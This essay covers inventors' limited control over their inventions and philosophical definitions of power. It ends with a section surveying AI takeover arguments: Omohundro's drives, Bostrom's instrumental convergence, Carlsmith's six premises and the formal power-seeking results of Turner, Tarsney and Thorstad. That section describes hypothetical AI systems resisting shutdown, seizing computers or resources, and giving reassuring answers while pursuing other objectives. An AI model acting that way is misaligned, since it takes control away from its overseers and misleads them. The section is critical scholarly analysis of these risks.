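Someone who explains how a machine works keeps that knowledge, unlike someone who gives the machine away, and everyone who hears the explanation can pass it on. An inventor who can recall a faulty batch of dynamite therefore cannot take back the recipe once chemists know it.

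Inventors usually have to tell somebody about their inventions, because they need money, materials or customers. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that selling information is hard because buyers cannot judge its value until they have heard it, and by then they have it for free. Patents are one solution, but they make the invention public. Since 2000 the US patent office has published most applications eighteen months after the inventor files them, often before it has decided whether to grant the patent.

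Keeping the details secret may not help much if rivals can see that the invention works. Before 1945, any physicist proposing an atomic bomb had to persuade a government to spend a fortune on something that might fail. After Hiroshima, every government knew such a bomb was possible, even if the Americans told them nothing else.

Written instructions are not always enough to reproduce an invention, however. In the early 1970s the British sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. He found that none had succeeded using published papers alone. They all needed contact with somebody who had already built one, because the papers left out practical knowledge that the builders did not always realise mattered. BASF's engineers had similar knowledge of how to run ammonia plants, which their rivals could not get from a patent. Such knowledge can give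 an inventor or a company control of an invention for several years, until enough of the people who have it change jobs or somebody else works it out.

### Who gets the money

If knowledge is hard to keep, inventors should also find it hard to keep the profits. A company that finds a cheaper way to make something may be able to keep its price the same and take the saving as profit. If competitors copy it, the price falls and buyers get the saving instead. In a 2004 paper summarised in NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated how American non-farm businesses and their customers had divided these gains since the Second World War.

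He counted only the profit above a normal return for investment and risk as the innovators' share. He estimated that innovators kept about 7 per cent of the gain in the first year and about 2.2 per cent of the total over time. The extra profit shrank by 20 per cent a year as patents ran out and competitors copied or improved on the original.

Suppose a new process saves $100 million a year. The innovator keeps $7 million of that in the first year and 20 per cent less each year after that. After fifteen years the innovator has made about $34 million in extra profit, which is close to 2 per cent of the $1.5 billion saved in total. Nordhaus's model is more elaborate than this example.

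Investors may have expected innovators to keep a far larger share of the gains than Nordhaus estimated. Between 1995 and 2000 the value of American computing, software and telecommunications companies rose by about $6 trillion. Nordhaus calculated that such a rise could make sense if productivity in these industries had jumped and the companies could keep 90 per cent of the gains. At the rates he estimated, the same jump was worth about $400 billion.

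The 2.2 per cent is an average, and NBER notes that drug companies with strong patents may keep a large share while weather forecasters keep almost nothing. It also covers only what businesses keep, so the person who had the idea may get much less. Because Nordhaus started from gains in productivity, the figure leaves out harm. The makers of leaded petrol, for example, were not charged for most of the lead poisoning it caused.

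A low share of the profit is some evidence of weak control, since it suggests that competitors can soon sell something similar without the innovator's permission. But profit is an imperfect measure of control. A company that patents a process and then refuses to let anyone use it earns nothing from it, yet has almost complete control until the patent expires. A drug company may earn a great deal from a medicine that doctors prescribe for conditions the company never had in mind. Even two per cent of an enormous sum can be a fortune, which can buy considerable influence over other things, as Nobel's did through his prizes.

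### Gatling's gun and Salk's vaccine

Richard Gatling, who patented his hand-cranked machine gun in 1862, seems to be a clear example of an inventor whose invention did not have the effect he intended. In a letter quoted in American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun*, he recalled watching troops leave Indianapolis for the American Civil War and come back wounded, sick or dead, with most of the deaths caused by disease. He thought that if a gun let one man do the work of a hundred, armies could be smaller and fewer soldiers would be exposed to battle and illness. Half a century later, machine guns helped kill millions of men in the largest armies the world had seen.

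The letter is weak evidence of what Gatling wanted in 1862. HistoryNet dates it to 1877, when he had been selling the gun for years and had an obvious reason to describe it as humane. He may have mainly wanted to sell guns, and if so, he succeeded. According to American Heritage, he had offered the gun to anyone who would buy it, including the Confederacy, and his company's demonstrators sometimes showed it off by firing on a potential customer's enemies.

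His prediction was also partly right. In 1882, 370 British troops with a few Gatling guns held Alexandria for four days against thousands of rioters and Egyptian soldiers. A small army could do the work of a large one when its enemies had no machine guns, which made it cheaper for European countries to conquer and hold colonies. But armies still had to be large when both sides had machine guns.

It is less fair to blame Gatling for the First World War. The US Army declared his gun obsolete in 1911, and the armies of 1914 used automatic guns based on Hiram Maxim's, which used their recoil to reload. American Heritage also repeats a claim that machine guns caused 92 per cent of the war's casualties, which is far too high because artillery caused more than half.

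People remember Gatling's hope and Nobel's hope for peace because both went so badly wrong. Collecting such stories, like collecting multiple discoveries, cannot show how common they are. A fairer test would start with inventions chosen for another reason. Ogburn and Thomas's list will do as a rough test, because they were looking for duplicates. It includes the sewing machine, the mechanical reaper, the typewriter, ether as an anaesthetic, and the laryngoscope, an instrument for looking down the throat. People have mostly used all of these as their inventors intended. The list leaves out inventions that nobody wanted, which are probably the most common disappointment for inventors.

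Inventors therefore seem fairly good at making a device perform a particular task, but much less successful when they hope it will change how people behave. Gatling's gun fired as fast as he wanted, and Nobel's explosives blasted rock. Neither man could make governments respond to better weapons by keeping smaller armies or giving up war.

Some inventors do achieve their larger aims. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder working in Mexico, wanted to reduce hunger. He developed wheat with short, stiff stems that could hold heavy heads of grain without falling over. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. The new wheat needed plenty of fertiliser and water, and wells in parts of India have been running dry, but the main result was the one he had worked for. He had help from governments and farmers who wanted bigger harvests as much as he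 did.

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine matched its inventor's aim even more closely. Salk killed the virus with formaldehyde and injected it, so that it would produce immunity without causing the disease. After a trial involving more than a million children, the American authorities licensed the vaccine in April 1955. Polio cases in the United States fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to about 5,600 in 1957. Salk took no patent and made no money from the vaccine, so he captured almost none of its value, even though it achieved what he intended.

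Salk had very little control over how his polio vaccine was used. Within weeks of the launch, children caught polio from vaccine made by one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, which had failed to kill all the virus. The outbreak paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. The government suspended vaccination and tightened the rules for manufacturers. In the early 1960s American doctors switched to Albert Sabin's vaccine, a weakened live virus that children could swallow on a lump of sugar. Salk objected until his death in 1995, because the live virus occasionally caused polio. The United States returned to an injected vaccine of Salk's type in 2000.

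## How theorists of power treated unintended effects, 1938 to 2005

Jonas Salk wanted to prevent polio, and his vaccine did, though he had little say over how others made or used it. Whether he counts as powerful depends on whether one judges power by results or by control. Since the 1930s, philosophers and social scientists have defined power in ways that would settle such cases differently. They disagree most sharply about unintended effects. Some count only the effects a person intended, and others reply that this makes it too easy for powerful people to disown the harm they do.

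### Getting what one intends

The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1938), in *Power*, defined power as "the production of intended effects". He thought people could have more or less of it, but that comparisons were often rough. If two artists both want to paint good pictures and get rich, and one only paints good pictures while the other only gets rich, nobody can say which has more power. Like the artist who got rich, Nobel achieved only one of his two aims, since he wanted a profitable business and peace between nations but got only the business. A camper who accidentally burns down a forest has no power on this definition, however large the fire.

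In 1979 the sociologist Dennis Wrong defined power as the capacity of some people to produce intended and foreseen effects on others. People can have this capacity without using it. The word "foreseen" matters because people often aim at things they do not expect to get. Someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win, but winning would not show that they had power over the draw.

Wrong seems to have been less strict than his definition suggests. OpEdNews reads him as also counting side effects that a person foresaw but did not intend. If so, Nobel's companies exercised power over the victims of dynamite bombs only once they expected more bombings and kept selling dynamite.

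### What would have happened otherwise

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl suggested that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. If Dahl stood on a street corner and ordered American drivers to keep to the right, he would have no power over them, because they would do so anyway. A policeman who gets them to turn left when they would have gone straight ahead does have power over them.

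Dahl measured the amount of power by subtracting one probability from another:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B does something if A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A does not act. Dahl imagined a student called Jones who has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 per cent, so Dahl's power over Jones's holiday reading is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

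Dahl's formula for A's power, M, does not include what A wants. Dahl accepted this, although researchers will often consult A's intentions when they decide which response to count as positive. He gave the example of a father who asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn. The son would have stayed at home if his father had said nothing, but the request always sends him off swimming. M is the probability that he stays when asked minus the probability that he stays when not asked, or 0 − 1 = −1, which Dahl called negative power. Dahl also deliberately avoided the question of whether power is the same as causation.

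One can apply Dahl's formula to the physicists of 1939. Szilard asked Joliot to keep his results on neutrons secret, but Joliot published them, so Szilard's power over him was close to zero. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt had more effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that Roosevelt had a 30 per cent chance of setting up a uranium committee that year without the letter and an 80 per cent chance with it. Einstein's power over that decision would then be 0.5, though historians disagree about the real probabilities. Dahl also thought that a statement about power should specify its scope, meaning the responses that one person can produce in another. A statement about Einstein's power to get a committee appointed would therefore not cover where the next president dropped a bomb.

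The formula does not count people whose help turned out to be unnecessary. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, the political philosopher Arash Abizadeh (2025) imagines three assassins pushing a car over a cliff with their victim tied up in the boot. Any two of them could have done it, so the victim would have died without any one assassin's help, yet it would be absurd to conclude that none of them exercised any power. Abizadeh answers that each belonged to a pair whose efforts were enough, though neither member could have done it alone. Nobel's smokeless powder raises a similar problem, because the armies of 1914 would almost certainly have had such powder without him. This limits what he could have prevented by refusing to make it, but it does not show that he had no part in arming them.

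Dahl considered only **power-over**, the ability to get other people to act as they otherwise would not. **Power-to** is the ability to do a wide range of things oneself, such as blasting a railway tunnel through the Alps. The two overlap because getting others to comply is one of the things a person may be able to do.

### The careless powerful

Steven Lukes, a British political and social theorist, published a short book on power in 1974 and greatly expanded it in 2005. The original mainly covered how some people use power against the interests of others. In the expanded edition of *Power*, Lukes (2005) preferred to define power more broadly, as the ability to bring about significant effects by furthering one's own interests or affecting other people's, for better or worse. He warned against confusing this ability with the resources behind it. The United States, for example, had far more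 weapons than its enemies in Vietnam but still could not get its way.

Lukes thought that powerful people need not intend the effects of their power. A company that raises its prices changes what thousands of strangers can afford, perhaps without considering them. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) adds the examples of investors whose decisions cost unknown people their jobs, and officials who follow a routine procedure without foreseeing its effects. These examples are strong because, if power required intention, a minister could reduce his power over the public by refusing to read reports about how his policies affected them.

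Lukes and Haglund ask whether a person's power can be confined to what they know and foresee. To some extent it can, because ignorance can deprive people of power as well as keep them from noticing the power they have. Anyone standing in front of a safe is physically able to dial the right numbers, but a burglar who does not know the combination and has only five minutes lacks the power to open it.

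Lukes counted unintended effects as exercises of power only if the person could have foreseen them. He contrasted a drug company that sells a dangerous medicine with cigarette companies before anybody suspected that smoking was harmful. The drug company has exercised power over its customers even if its managers did not know about the danger, because they could have found out. The early cigarette companies could not have found out, so Lukes thought it pointless to say that they had exercised this power over smokers. The same distinction applies to Thomas Midgley's inventions. He could have foreseen that leaded petrol would poison people, but in 1928 he had no way to know that CFCs would damage the ozone layer.

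Foreseeability mattered to Lukes because he thought one purpose of identifying the powerful is to hold them responsible. He also required that they could have acted differently. Here he drew on the American sociologist C. Wright Mills, who used "fate" for events that no identifiable group could decide or foresee.

In *Nobody to Shoot?*, Hayward and Lukes (2012) debate whether this leaves too much out. In many older American cities, poor people and racial minorities struggle to find decent housing. Lukes says that a landlord who discriminates has power, and so does an official who could help but does not. But part of the problem arises from many ordinary decisions by buyers, lenders and planners, none of whom could control the combined outcome, and Lukes does not call this power. Clarissa Hayward, a political scientist, replies that these constraints also come from human actions and that people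 can often change them, so a theory of power should cover them too.

No single chemist or manufacturer could have stopped smokeless powder from spreading before 1914 and being used in the next war. Hayward's approach focuses on the rivalry that made each country want it, while Lukes's focuses on people who could have acted together, such as the governments that met at The Hague in 1899 and restricted some other weapons. Both approaches seem more useful than asking what Nobel should have done alone, although Hayward's leaves it less clear who had the power.

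### Too many causes

Theorists who say power does not require intention have to explain why not every cause is a form of power. In June 1914 a driver took a wrong turn in Sarajevo and stopped the car near the man who then shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand. The driver's mistake helped start the First World War, but it would be strange to call him one of the most powerful people in Europe.

Lukes can exclude the driver, who could not have foreseen the result, but not so easily the careless camper, who must have known that a smouldering fire might spread and could have poured water on it. On Lukes's test, the camper exercised power over everyone who owned part of the forest. Lukes also suggests that people who can do what they intend have more power if they also produce significant unintended consequences. That seems wrong as a general rule, because a fire chief who saves the sawmill and accidentally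 burns down the school is not more powerful than one who saves both.

The political theorist Peter Morriss, who published a book on power in 1987, avoided this problem by distinguishing between affecting something, which means changing it, and effecting an outcome, which means accomplishing it. Abizadeh repeats Morriss's example of a man who takes out his wallet to give money to a beggar and is robbed. By showing the wallet, the man helped to cause the robbery, but he did not exercise power over the thief. An undercover police officer who took out a wallet in the same way to trap a known mugger would be exercising power, because the officer wanted the mugger to strike.

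Morriss also thought that people have different reasons for wanting to know who is powerful. A spy agency deciding whom to bribe needs to know who can deliver results, a judge needs to know whom to blame, and a reformer may want to know whether a society leaves its citizens able to meet their own needs. These different reasons explain much of the disagreement. The judge will be interested in the camper, but the spy agency won't, because the fire doesn't show that he can deliver the results it wants.

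According to Lukes, Morriss saw only a negative connection between power and responsibility, in that people can escape blame by showing they had no power to prevent something. It does not follow that everyone who deserves blame was powerful. A camper who starts a fire may have behaved disgracefully and still have had no power over it once it had spread. Lukes thinks Morriss separates the two ideas too sharply, because in practice we decide who is powerful partly by asking who should answer for what happened.

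Some theorists have proposed a requirement weaker than intention. White (1971), in *Power and Intention*, argued that people exercising power normally need only a favourable attitude to the effects, since much of the debate had exaggerated how far people reason about what they do. Abizadeh has developed the similar idea that, in the ordinary case, people exercise power if they welcome the outcome, bring it about by acting intentionally, and act partly because of what they welcome.

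This requirement can cover harm that people regret. Abizadeh gives the example of upper-class people who foreseeably help to keep others poor. They might prefer not to, but they like the arrangement as a whole enough to carry on. Nobel may have felt much the same about bombings. He must have disliked them, but he preferred selling dynamite, even if some of it was used in bombings, to not selling it.

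The drug company that never tested its medicine is a harder case, because its managers had no attitude to a danger they had not thought about. But they could have tested the medicine and could have withdrawn it, so they had power over whether people took it, even if they never considered using that power to protect anyone. The argument about careless people is therefore a good reason not to require an actual intention, but a much weaker reason to stop connecting power with what someone could achieve if they wanted to. The company has this ability for as long as it can recall the drug, while the camper loses it once his fire spreads out of his control.

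### Power and luck

People can also get what they want without trying. In 1980 the political philosopher Brian Barry, whose definitions Lukes and Haglund quote, called the probability of this "luck". He called the amount by which trying increases people's chance of getting what they want "decisiveness".

Suppose a town councillor wants a new bridge. The council has a 70 per cent chance of approving it if she stays at home and a 75 per cent chance if she campaigns for it. In Barry's terms, her luck is 0.70 and her decisiveness, the difference her campaign makes, is only 0.05. Another councillor wants to close the library, which has a 5 per cent chance of happening if he does nothing and a 45 per cent chance if he campaigns. He is less likely to get his way, but his decisiveness is 0.40. To judge their power, Barry would also ask how likely each would be to succeed if their colleagues had other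 preferences, because he measured power by how much opposition a person can overcome.

From 1991 the political scientist Keith Dowding extended this to whole groups. He argued that some people are systematically lucky because the way society works tends to give them what they want. He told Zan Boag of *New Philosopher* magazine that he got the idea from studying British farmers after the Second World War. They made up about 2 per cent of voters and were not concentrated in marginal seats, yet Labour and Conservative governments both looked after them. Dowding reasoned that the country needed food production for strategic reasons, so the government already wanted much of what the farmers wanted.

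Dowding said that capitalists are systematically lucky because elected governments do not want to damage the economy. Lukes and Haglund object that luck explains nothing, and that the phrase "systematic luck" makes political choices look like accidents. They reply that capitalists influence governments by deciding where to invest, whether or not they mean to. They also point out that Scandinavian countries distribute income very differently from other capitalist countries, which suggests that the power of business depends on political decisions.

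Dowding answered in the interview with Boag that he does not mean only chance by "luck". He agreed that privilege tends to reproduce itself, but thought it important to know whether anyone is acting to preserve it. Stopping people who are defending their advantages requires different measures from changing a system that favours people even when they do nothing.

We can test who is right in a particular case by asking whether people would still have got their way if they had wanted something else. Abizadeh describes a mafia boss whose men guess what he would like and do it without a word from him. He is clearly powerful, because if he had wanted something different, they would have done that instead. The farmers look less powerful on this test. If they had wanted subsidies for growing tulips, the government's worries about food would have given it no reason to agree. Investors fall between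 the two, since a government may change its tax policy to suit them but will not do whatever they like.

Inventors depend on luck more than their admirers usually admit, because they cannot control how customers use their inventions. Nobel could not make a customer use dynamite to blast rock rather than to kill a tsar, but he rarely needed to, because nearly all of his customers wanted to blast rock.

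### The four men compared

In the table below, the size of an effect is that of the invention or action itself, not the man's counterfactual influence.

| Case | Size of effect | Intended | Foreseen | Able to redirect or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel: dynamite in mines and tunnels | Very large | Yes | Yes | For some years, through patents |
| Nobel: dynamite in bombs | Small compared with mining | No | After the first attacks | Only his own sales |
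| Nobel: smokeless powder in guns | Large | Yes | Yes | Only his own sales |
| Haber: ammonia in fertiliser | Helps feed almost half of humanity | Yes | Yes, but probably not the scale | Very little after 1909 |
| Haber: ammonia in explosives | Large by the end of the war | Only from 1914, as far as anyone knows | Probably | A little, in 1914 |
| Haber: chlorine at Ypres | About 1,000 dead, no lasting breakthrough | Yes | Partly | Partly |
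| Haber: Zyklon B in gas chambers | Most of the 1.1 million murders at Auschwitz | No | No | No |
| Einstein: letter to Roosevelt | Bomb sooner by months at most | Yes | Yes | No |
| Szilard: work towards a chain reaction | Larger than Einstein's | Yes | Yes | Briefly, if rivals had agreed |
| Einstein and Szilard: bombing of Japan | 110,000 to 210,000 dead by the end of 1945 | No | Not in 1939; Szilard did by 1945 | No, though Szilard tried |

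Haber at Ypres is the hardest entry to classify, because he got only one of the two results he wanted. The gas drove men out of their trenches, but it did not help win the war. By Russell's definition, he therefore had some power, though less than he hoped for. By Dahl's, he had a great deal of power over the opposing soldiers, who fled positions they would otherwise have held. By Lukes's, he also had a great deal of power, because he helped do serious and foreseeable harm to thousands of people.

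Haber's power over his own side is less clear. The army had delegated his authority over the gas troops and could take it back. He might have delayed the attack by months if he had changed his mind in January 1915, but by the night before it, the cylinders were in the ground and the troops could have opened them without him. He also had no authority over the reserves needed to follow up the attack.

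Haber had a good deal of power over whether and how the gas was ready, but very little over what the generals did next. He could not move a single reserve battalion, which is better evidence of the limits of his power than his failure to get the victory he wanted. Lukes accepts that consequences which frustrate a person's intentions may be a sign that the person could not control events. But failing to win a war is weak evidence about anyone's power when the other side is trying just as hard to win it. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, commanded the German army and did not get his victory either.

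The entry for explosives depends on the date. In 1909 explosives were at most a use of ammonia that Haber could have foreseen. By January 1915, when he helped arrange the nitric acid contract, he plainly intended that use, but he had long since lost control of the process to BASF and could no longer have prevented it.

Zyklon B is easier to classify. Haber's work had some influence on the killings, but he died before they began and had no power over them under any of these definitions. Only Lukes's definition leaves room for doubt, because Haber had already seen chemists help Spain gas civilians in Morocco, and one could ask whether he should have imagined something worse. Even so, it is hard to see how he could have foreseen Auschwitz.

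In Barry's terms, Einstein and Szilard were lucky that Hitler never had a monopoly on the atomic bomb, because Germany would have failed to build one whether or not Einstein had signed the letter. They had some power over American research, and would have needed it if the German programme had gone better.

Einstein's power also depended heavily on circumstances. Lukes distinguishes abilities that work only under the conditions of the moment from those that work under many conditions. Einstein's signature helped in 1939, when Roosevelt was willing to listen, but not in 1945, when Roosevelt died before the new letter reached him.

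Szilard's clearest exercise of power came in 1940, when he got Fermi to withhold his graphite measurement. On Dahl's definition this was power over Fermi, who would otherwise have published it. Lukes would also count the silence itself as an exercise of power, because he sees no reason to exclude a failure to act if it has significant consequences. It is harder to say whether the silence gave Szilard power over the German programme, because nobody knows what the Germans would have done with Fermi's figure.

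## What kind of power AI takeover arguments require, 2008 to 2026

Bertrand Russell could judge people's power by whether they got the effects they intended, because he could ask what they had intended. Nobody knows what goals a future AI system will have. People who worry about AI takeover therefore start from things that are useful for any goal, and predict that a capable system will try to get them. They use "power" to mean those things.

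### Useful for almost anything

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI system with a harmless goal could still do harm. A system whose only goal is to win at chess would win more often with more computers and could not win if someone switched it off, so it would have a reason to acquire computers and to stay switched on. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

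In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not have goals that people would approve of. He also named **instrumental convergence**, the claim that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The usual examples are survival, greater intelligence, better technology, more resources and keeping one's goals unchanged. The last is useful because a system whose goal is to make paperclips, for example, will probably make fewer of them if somebody changes that goal.

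The philosopher Christian Tarsney points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that neither Omohundro nor Bostrom said much about power. Later writers used the word because it seemed to cover most of the goals the two had listed. Technology is among those goals, so the careers of inventors are relevant.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote one of the most detailed versions of the argument while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It has six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. By 2070:

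1. People will be able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. These systems will make plans to achieve objectives and will understand how gaining power could help.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive enough to use.
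4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do a great deal of damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth between them.
5. This will grow until almost all humans have permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it will destroy humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith thought the first premise about 65 per cent likely and put the chance of the whole sequence at about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

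He used "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. He distinguished seeking power from merely causing damage. Radioactive contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or anticipate what the cleaning crew will do. He also imagined an AI system that runs an electricity grid and, because of a fault in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. That could do serious harm, but the system would be seeking power only if it did something like breaking into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisting engineers who tried to take it off the grid.

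Carlsmith gives forest fires as an example of something that does not plan, so the camper's fire described earlier would not qualify, whatever its size. CFCs would not qualify either, because they could not act to reverse the Montreal Protocol. Carlsmith thinks people are much more likely to notice and contain a problem caused by something that does not plan before it becomes existential. The size of an unintended effect is therefore poor evidence for his argument, which depends on what a system would do when people tried to stop it.

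One objection is that most people do not seem to seek much power, although they can plan and know what power is for. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how hard power is to get. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Scruples also hold people back, as do rivals about as capable as they are. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the prediction depend heavily on how easily a system could get power and what else it cared about.

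Other sceptics say that humans seek power because evolution favoured those who did, and that AI systems will have a different history. Carlsmith answers that the argument depends on power being useful, not on AI systems resembling humans. He cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated room. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, yet they learned to seize the ramps and lock them away before the seekers could use them. A system can therefore learn to take control of resources without being directly rewarded for it. But the simulation was very simple, and nobody was trying to train the players out of this behaviour. Carlsmith accepts that training might produce systems that plan well but never consider seizing power.

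He also distinguishes seeking power from getting it. A system might need money, computers, laboratories or human helpers, and people with their own AI systems might stop it. But humanity could lose power without any single AI ruling the world, just as the fate of chimpanzees depends largely on humans even though no single human rules them.

### Putting power into symbols

Alexander Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea of usefulness for many goals into a formula. Imagine placing an agent in some situation, giving it a goal at random and recording how well it could do. Then repeat this with a new goal, many times over. The agent's power in that situation is, in essence, its average score:

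POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

The agent's starting state is s. R is a goal, which assigns a reward to every state, and R(s) is the reward for the starting state. V(s) is the largest total reward that an agent with that goal could collect from s onwards. E is the average over all the goals the agent might have. γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent had no control over where it started. The fraction at the front turns a total over time into an average per step. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent moves to a state worth r and stays there. Its later rewards are 0.9r + 0.81r + 0.729r and so on, for a total of 9r. Multiplying by (1 − 0.9)/0.9, or one ninth, gives r again.

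This is close to the everyday test for goal-directed power, since someone who gets one wish by luck will not score well once the goals vary. But the answer depends on which goals are averaged. As Turner and colleagues point out, if the only possible goal were to be switched off, an agent would have the most power when it was switched off.

### An inventor with two choices

The following hypothetical example, which is not from Turner and colleagues, applies their definition to an inventor. Suppose there are five possible outcomes. In one, the invention stays secret and the status quo continues. In the other four, people use it mainly for farming, mining, medicine or war. Each outcome's value to the agent is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. Whichever outcome occurs is permanent, so γ cancels out.

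**No choice.** A bystander has to accept whatever happens. One random number between 0 and 1 averages 0.5, so the bystander's power is 0.5.

Another agent can freely pick any of the five outcomes, so it takes the best. Five random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into six gaps, which are equally long on average. The highest point has one gap above it and five below, so the agent's power is 5/6, or about 0.833.

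The inventor can keep the secret or publish it. If he publishes, other people pick one of the four new uses at random. He knows how much he would like each use but not which one they will pick, so he compares the value of the status quo with m, the average value of the four uses.

- The status quo is worth less than m with probability m. He then publishes and expects m, which contributes m × m = m² to his overall average.
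- The status quo is worth more than m with probability 1 − m. He then withholds, and the status quo is worth (1 + m)/2 on average. This contributes (1 − m) × (1 + m)/2 = (1 − m²)/2.

Together these come to (1 + m²)/2. It remains to find the average of m², which equals the square of m's average plus its variance, a measure of how much m varies. The average of m is 1/2. One random number between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, and averaging four of them divides this by four:

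Average of m² = 1/4 + 1/48 = 13/48

Inventor's power = (1 + 13/48)/2 = 61/96 ≈ 0.635

Suppose the inventor publishes and other people choose mining, while in a separate world the agent with a free choice also chooses mining. They have equal influence, because both replaced the same status quo with the same new use. But the agent has more power, because people would have got medicine if the agent had preferred it. An inventor who preferred medicine could only have published and hoped that others would choose it, or kept the invention secret.

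Publishing also reduces the inventor's power from 0.635 to 0.5, even though he changes the world by doing it, because other people are then choosing and he is in the bystander's position. If a rival is about to publish the same invention, the inventor's power is only 0.5 from the start, because keeping his own secret will not preserve the status quo. Nobel was in roughly this position with smokeless powder once Vieille had made his own.

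The exact figures depend on the made-up assumptions, especially that other people choose at random. Real people might share the inventor's tastes, and he might then do very well. But that would be luck in Barry's sense, unless they would also have followed him if he had wanted something else.

### When one can predict that a system will seek power

Turner and colleagues also asked whether most goals would give an agent a reason to seek power. Suppose a robot can either switch itself off or stay on and then choose between two rooms, and the three outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 1 to it in some order. Being off is worth most in two of the six possible orders. In the other four, one of the rooms is worth most, so the robot does best by staying on. Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version of this result, showing that where an agent can be shut down, most goals tend to favour staying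 on and keeping options open.

Seeking power is not always the best plan, though. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes an example in which one move gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3) but is the best move for only a third of its possible goals. The same numbers can arise when a main road leads to three towns and a short cut leads to only two of them. The main road offers more choice, but two times out of three the driver's favourite town is on the short cut, so the driver has no reason to take the main road.

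Tarsney drops some of Turner and colleagues' assumptions, such as the discounting of later rewards. He defines power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. By this standard, the agent with a free choice in the example above has more power than the inventor. It can match either of his options, by keeping the status quo or by picking one of the four new uses at random, and it can also choose a use directly. This ranking does not depend on the random numbers, so it is more secure than the figures of 0.833 and 0.635.

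Most real choices are less clear, because gaining one option usually means losing another. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. His proof works for any number of outcomes from three upwards. With five, an agent might have to choose between these two abilities:

- It can rule out one outcome, leaving the other four with a probability of 1/4 each.
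- It can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/7, leaving the other four with 1/7 each.

An agent that dreads one outcome (worth 0) and is equally happy with the rest (worth 1) should rule out the one it dreads. That guarantees it a value of 1, while raising the probability of an outcome it likes would give it an expected value of only 6/7. Szilard in 1939 resembled this agent, because above all he did not want Hitler to be the only person with an atomic bomb. An agent that wants just one outcome should instead raise the probability of that outcome, which would give it 3/7, rather than rule out another, which would give it 1/4. So nobody could say which ability gives an agent more power without knowing something about what it wants.

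The problem mostly disappears if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal would then favour taking that chance, unless the agent was already content or would have to give up too much to try. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of fairly little use for predicting what AI systems will do in a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things. This weakens one part of Carlsmith's case, which he wants to cover a world of many competing AI systems. In such a world, the claim that power is useful for almost any goal supports his argument less, and he would need to know more about what the systems wanted and what they stood to lose.

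### From useful to catastrophic

David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but thinks this proves much less than people suppose. He distinguishes three claims: that some things would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would probably pursue those things, and that many agents would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The AI takeover argument needs the third claim, but Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly argued for the first two.

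Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his aims, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money, few would commit a serious crime to get it, and hardly anybody tries to rule the world. An AI system might likewise want more power without being willing to disempower humanity to get it.

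Carlsmith could reply that he is talking about systems whose objectives have gone wrong, and that these may lack scruples. Thorstad answers that objectives can go wrong by a little or a lot. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. He describes several experiments in which AI systems learned the wrong goal, including one that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. But many of these systems were very simple, and none of their mistakes comes close to a willingness to disempower humanity.

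He thinks that language models are much less likely to misunderstand their instructions in this way. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, whether it would give every living person tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that such a model can tell what people would want, but weaker evidence about what a system would do with a real opportunity to gain power. Carlsmith had already argued in 2021 that the difficulty lies in getting systems to pursue the right objectives, not in getting them to understand those objectives, and that a system that sought wider use would have a reason to give reassuring answers. But if good answers count for little, it becomes harder to say what evidence would show that a system is safe. It would be more informative to observe what systems do with real money and real computers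 when they have no reason to think anyone is watching.

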